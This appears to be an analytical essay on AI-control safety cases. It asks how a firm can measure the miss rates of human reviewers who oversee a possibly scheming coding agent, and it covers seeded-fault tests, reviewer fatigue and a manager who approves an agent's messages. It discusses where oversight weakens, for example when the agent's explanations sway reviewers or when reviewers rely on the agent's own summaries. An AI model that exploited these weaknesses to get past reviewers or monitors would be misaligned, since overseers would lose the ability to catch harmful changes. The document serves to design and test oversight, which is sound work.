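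*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* cites the CrowdStrike outage and similar failures. These failures are evidence against the premise that employees under ordinary oversight can't cause severe harm, but they don't show whether an AI is harder to oversee than an employee. RobotCorp could test that by planting the same faults in code from both, but it would still need to know how many faults it can safely miss.

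The replacement claim is that RobotCorp's checks prevent or detect at least a share *E* of seeded harmful changes before they enter the product, with a false-alarm rate that the developers can work with. Without the condition on false alarms, RobotCorp could reach a perfect *E* by blocking every change. The claim assumes an adversary that codes at least as well as the company's best reviewer and knows how the review works, but can't alter the checking tools or the records.

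The team hasn't given *E* a value, except that it should follow from the 1 in 40,000. To see roughly what that implies, suppose that the agent makes one harmful change in the three months, and that the physical safeguards fail to contain one harmful change in 1,000. If the code checks and the safeguards fail independently, RobotCorp needs

$$(1 - E) \times \frac{1}{1{,}000} \le \frac{1}{40{,}000}$$

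so *E* has to be at least 0.975. If the physical safeguards fail one time in 100, *E* has to be at least 0.9975. People checking AI have not come close to either figure in experiments, so RobotCorp could hardly rely on reviewers alone.

The claim also applies only to a particular version of the model, the software that connects it to its tools, and its set of permissions. If any of these changes, the agent loses the right to add code to the product and can only propose changes until RobotCorp has repeated the tests. Otherwise, the agent in the third month of a three-month claim might not be the one that RobotCorp tested.

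### Moving the weight away from reviewers

At RobotCorp, every code change must match an approved requirement. Several automated tools test each change in an environment the agent can't alter, and other software analyses all the agent's changes together. Two people review any change that affects safety. If RobotCorp confirms that the agent has schemed, it suspends the agent and removes its recent code from every product under development.

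The main human check is a two-person review. The engineer who gave the agent the task can't review the result, and reviewers first read the code without the agent's explanation. To test this review process, the team proposes a trial with two groups of reviewers, only one of which sees the explanation. The trial would record how many faults each group catches and whether reviewers catch fewer as they work through more changes.

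Nobody has run this trial. The paper lists its results, like all the other evidence for the code checks, as still to be gathered. RobotCorp's claim about its reviewers is well designed, but their miss rate is therefore still unmeasured.

The trial would also need to measure how many faults people catch in total, because *E* depends on that number and a difference between the groups would only show whether hiding the explanation helps. The two reviewers of each change should record their findings separately, or RobotCorp won't know how often both miss the same fault.

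The team treats the withdrawal as cancelling four earlier objections, including that the agent writes more code than people can read and that its descriptions can sway reviewers. The team reasons that these objections matter only if the argument needs reviewers to outperform the agent, which it no longer does. This seems too generous, because both problems could still weaken the two-person review. The paper also lists the influence of the agent's descriptions as a defeater in another part of the case.

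Relying more on software and physical limits makes sense because they depend less on what people do. The order of controls for medical devices follows the same reasoning. The team expects some faults to get past both reviewers and relies on the automated tools to catch them.

This is still human oversight in the sense that people approve some changes and can stop the agent, but the reviewers should get credit only for the harmful changes they catch that the automated tools miss. Suppose RobotCorp seeds 100 harmful changes. The tools stop 95, and the reviewers working alone would stop 60, but the reviewers catch only one of the five that the tools miss. Adding the reviewers reduces the number that get through from five to four, so their risk reduction factor is 1.25. Using their solo result would give a factor of 2.5, because they would reduce the number that get through from 100 to 40.

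At the software company He and colleagues studied, automated review overtook human review in coverage within months of the company's target for doubling output. RobotCorp would make a similar shift on purpose, with a claim it could test. It would also have to keep the automated checks independent of the agent. Under the team's rules, a tool the agent helped write doesn't count towards the variety of tools, and the agent's own tests don't count as evidence until something else confirms them.

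People may be most useful where the software has nothing to compare the code with. The first check can confirm that a change matches an approved requirement, but not that the requirement was right.

### Eight claims about a reviewer

RobotCorp has to repeat its tests when the model, its connecting software or its permissions change, but not when the review team changes, so it could halve the team and keep the same credit for oversight. One role-player noticed part of this problem and was unsure how overseers would behave under pressure to work faster. The role-player also worried that the agent might become more capable as it got to know the code and the reviewers, without any change that would trigger a new test.

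A reusable argument therefore needs claims about the people as well as the AI. Its main claim could be: "In this setting, reviewers stop at least nine in ten harmful actions before they take effect, and reject no more than one in 20 good ones." The figures will vary with the use. Eight claims can support it:

| Claim | Suitable evidence | Defeater | Event that withdraws the credit |
|---|---|---|---|
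| Role: a named person decides before the action takes effect | Logs that match every action to a decision | Users can turn approval off | An action runs without a decision |
| Information: the reviewer can see what the action will do and what the user allowed | Comprehension questions about real requests | The display omits earlier steps that matter | The display changes, or the agent gets a new tool |
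| Time: the reviewer has long enough for each decision | Decision times, compared with the hours available in a busy week | Requests increase but staff don't | Workload exceeds the level in the test |
| Competence: the reviewer can recognise errors in this kind of work | Results on known errors of the same kind | The training covered AI in general, not this work | An untested reviewer starts, or the agent gets a new type of task |
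| Authority: a rejection stops the action | Records of what happened after past rejections | Managers reverse rejections to save time | A manager overrules or punishes a justified rejection |
| Detection: the reviewer stops the claimed share of harmful actions, with tolerable false alarms | A seeded test in the ordinary queue | The seeded errors are easier than real ones | A test result falls below the claim, or an audit finds too many misses |
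| Independence: the reviewer doesn't fail for the same reasons as the AI or the other controls | A count of the seeded errors that both miss | The reviewer relies on the agent's own summary | The agent starts to write the summaries or tools that the reviewer uses |
| Durability: performance stays at the tested level | Repeated tests, compared over time | Reviewers relax as errors become rarer | The AI or the review team changes, or a test is overdue |

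Only the detection test produces a miss rate. Evidence for the other claims gives reasons to expect the same rate in ordinary work, and can reveal a problem before the next test. A firm with evidence for every claim except detection may have an effective reviewer, but it has no miss rate to put in the safety case.

When one of the events in the last column occurs, the firm should set the reviewer's miss rate to 1 until it has new evidence, and limit the AI to what the remaining controls can support. It may also need to recheck earlier approvals. RobotCorp's team makes a similar point about robots already in use. Suspending the agent doesn't remove its code from them, so a confirmed case of scheming would trigger an audit of those robots and possibly a recall.

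The team also devised a test of whether a decision-maker understands how much depends on the reviewers. An expert hypothetically halves the reviewers' capacity, and the decision-maker predicts which claims would become weaker. The team hasn't tried the test yet, but adding it to any safety case would take little work.

### A manager who approves an agent's messages

Suppose a firm's agent prepares documents and sends them to suppliers, and an office manager must approve each message before it goes out. Some evidence about this kind of work already exists.

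The firm can use its message logs to show that no message goes out without the manager's decision. The claim about the manager's role fails if the manager can tell the agent to stop asking. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* explains that some users do this because they would otherwise face hundreds of prompts in a session.

The manager also needs the right information. According to Mitchell and colleagues, current interfaces aren't designed for how much an approver has to keep in mind. In Hossain and colleagues' experiment, reviewers scored 57% on comprehension with a short description of the action and 82% with a display arranged around the action's consequence. The firm could test its manager's comprehension with similar questions. It should also make sure that the display shows when information is missing. Hossain and colleagues' software has a separate "unknown" result for this, so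 that an incomplete history isn't mistaken for a safe one.

At the median of 33 seconds per decision with that display, the time claim would hold for 100 messages, which take 55 minutes, but fail for 1,000, which take more than nine hours.

For competence, *Looks Fine to Me* suggests testing knowledge of the work itself. Participants resolved 28 of 71 hidden defects in an AI agent's code. Beginner programmers resolved 17%, intermediate ones 39% and advanced ones 57%, though only six participants were beginners and seven were advanced. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. The firm should therefore check whether the manager knows the suppliers and their contracts, and give little weight to a general course on AI. It shouldn't rely on the manager's confidence, since participants were usually confident even when they missed a defect.

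Records of past rejections would be good evidence of authority, unless the sales director regularly gets them reversed.

The detection claim needs both error rates. With the best display, reviewers in Hossain and colleagues' experiment stopped 76% of unsafe actions and rejected 14% of legitimate ones. If only five of the firm's 1,000 messages were unsafe and the rates stayed the same, the manager would stop about four of them and wrongly reject about 140 others. The firm probably wouldn't put up with that for long. If the manager responded by approving more readily, more unsafe messages would get through.

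Independence is a problem because the manager relies on software to describe the consequences. If the software detects 89% of violations, as Hossain and colleagues' did, and the manager stops 76% of those and none of the others, the overall share is

$$0.89 \times 0.76 \approx 0.68$$

so nearly a third get through. The manager might notice a few without help, which would improve the figure slightly. Alternatively, the firm could let the software block what it detects. In one of the researchers' tests, this reduced the share of unsafe actions that an agent carried out from 43% to 5%. The manager would then earn credit only for violations that the software missed.

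Finally, the manager's performance has to last. In *Looks Fine to Me*, participants caught the hidden defect in 12 of 24 tasks that came straight after a visible failure by the agent. When one correct task came in between, they caught it in only 1 of 11. The second result comes from six people, but it suggests that the alertness a failure produces can disappear quickly. If the firm tested its manager the day after an embarrassing mistake, the result would probably overstate the manager's usual performance.

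### Choosing which decisions people make

Asking for approval more often can make oversight worse. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) contrasts a system that sends its reviewer five actions a day with one that sends 500. The second is not necessarily safer, because every request uses up attention and makes the reviewer more likely to approve the next one without reading it. The paper's results come from modelling, not from observing reviewers, but they are consistent with the decline over a session in Anthropic's seeded test.

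An international consensus on AI safety, drawn from a meeting in Singapore in May 2026, had more than 100 contributors from companies, governments, universities and civil society in 13 countries. They concluded that people can't approve every action as agents take on longer tasks, and recommended human decisions at defined points, chosen according to how risky, reversible and sensitive the action is. Between those points, people can monitor the agent live, review actions in batches or get help from other AI systems. Singapore's framework for AI agents suggests four triggers for approval: high stakes, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour and limits that the user has set.

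The office manager might review only contracts, payment details and messages to new recipients. That would leave more time for each decision, but the firm could count the review as a mitigation only for the messages the manager sees. If software selects those messages, the firm also has to measure how many harmful ones it misses.

The consensus would let organisations relax approval requirements as an agent proves reliable. This is reasonable when mistakes do little harm and are easy to reverse. Anthropic's usage data suggest that people do something similar on their own, since experienced users approve more actions automatically but also interrupt the agent more often. For severe harms, a good record is weaker evidence. It may include bad actions that a tired reviewer approved and nobody has discovered, and it is probably too short to reveal rare failures. RobotCorp's rule is safer in these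 cases, because the agent has to pass a test to get its permissions and loses them whenever it changes.

### Seeded errors and real ones

A seeded test can include only the errors its writers think of. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, found that the choice of what to include can also change how people search. Their participants looked for a letter T among Ls, and a T was present in 10% of the ordinary trials. The researchers added 50 trials with known answers and gave feedback after each. This helped people find the T in the ordinary trials without noticeably increasing false alarms. In a later experiment with two possible targets, the benefit for each depended on how often it appeared in the added trials.

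If reviewers of AI respond in the same way, a hospital that seeds only tenfold overdoses may teach its clinicians to look for that error. The seeding would also help keep them alert, so the hospital couldn't stop seeding errors and still claim the same credit for human oversight. Finding letters on a screen is very different from judging a dose, so someone would need to test whether the effect carries over.

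Airport security already uses seeded tests continuously. In many countries, software inserts fake images of weapons into X-rays of real bags and notifies the screener afterwards. US screeners whose monthly score falls below a set standard have to retrain. An employer could likewise stop counting a low-scoring reviewer's oversight as a mitigation while still counting the rest of the team's.

Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, describe studies in which miss rates rose from 10% to 30% or 40% just because targets became rare. This happened mainly because people wanted more evidence before reporting a target, not because they had become worse at seeing one. In several of the studies, telling people after every trial whether they were right made this worse, apparently because it taught them how rare the targets were. An employer should probably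 tell reviewers about the seeded errors they miss, but confirming every correct approval might make them less careful.

No set of seeded errors will match the real ones perfectly. The tester can use past mistakes and near misses, along with errors written by people who had no part in designing the review, and report the results for each kind separately. If later audits show that reviewers miss real errors more often than seeded ones, the safety case should use the audit figure.

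### Harms too rare to test and tests that cost too much

RobotCorp can't directly test a claim of 1 in 40,000 over three months, because at exactly that rate it would expect one such harm in 10,000 years. It has to measure the code checks and the physical safeguards separately and combine the results, which works only if the two don't fail together. The team records a similar doubt about the code checks as a serious open defeater. It also can't measure how often the agent will scheme, so it assumes the worst case.

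Limits that work even when nobody recognises the error protect better against the most severe harms. RobotCorp has physical limits on its robots. The firm with the office agent could cap the size of payments and the number of recipients, or delay each message so that someone can recall it. These limits reduce the damage even from errors that nobody foresaw. The firm would then need the manager mainly for smaller, more common errors, which are the ones a seeded test can represent.

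The last objection is that gathering the evidence would take too much time and money. After 12 weeks, the RobotCorp team had a detailed structure but none of the new evidence, and it hadn't compared the price of the safeguards with the benefit of faster programming. Testing the office manager would take much less. Even 29 seeded messages, at 33 seconds each, would take only 16 minutes of the manager's time. Preparing believable messages would take far longer, and the firm couldn't reuse them often because the manager would start to recognise them. If the agent's developer released a new model every month, the firm would also need a new test each time.

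Before paying for any of this, the firm can set the manager's miss rate at 1 and see whether the other safeguards are enough. If they are, it doesn't need the test and can keep the manager for other reasons. If they aren't, it has to pay for the test or give the agent less to do.
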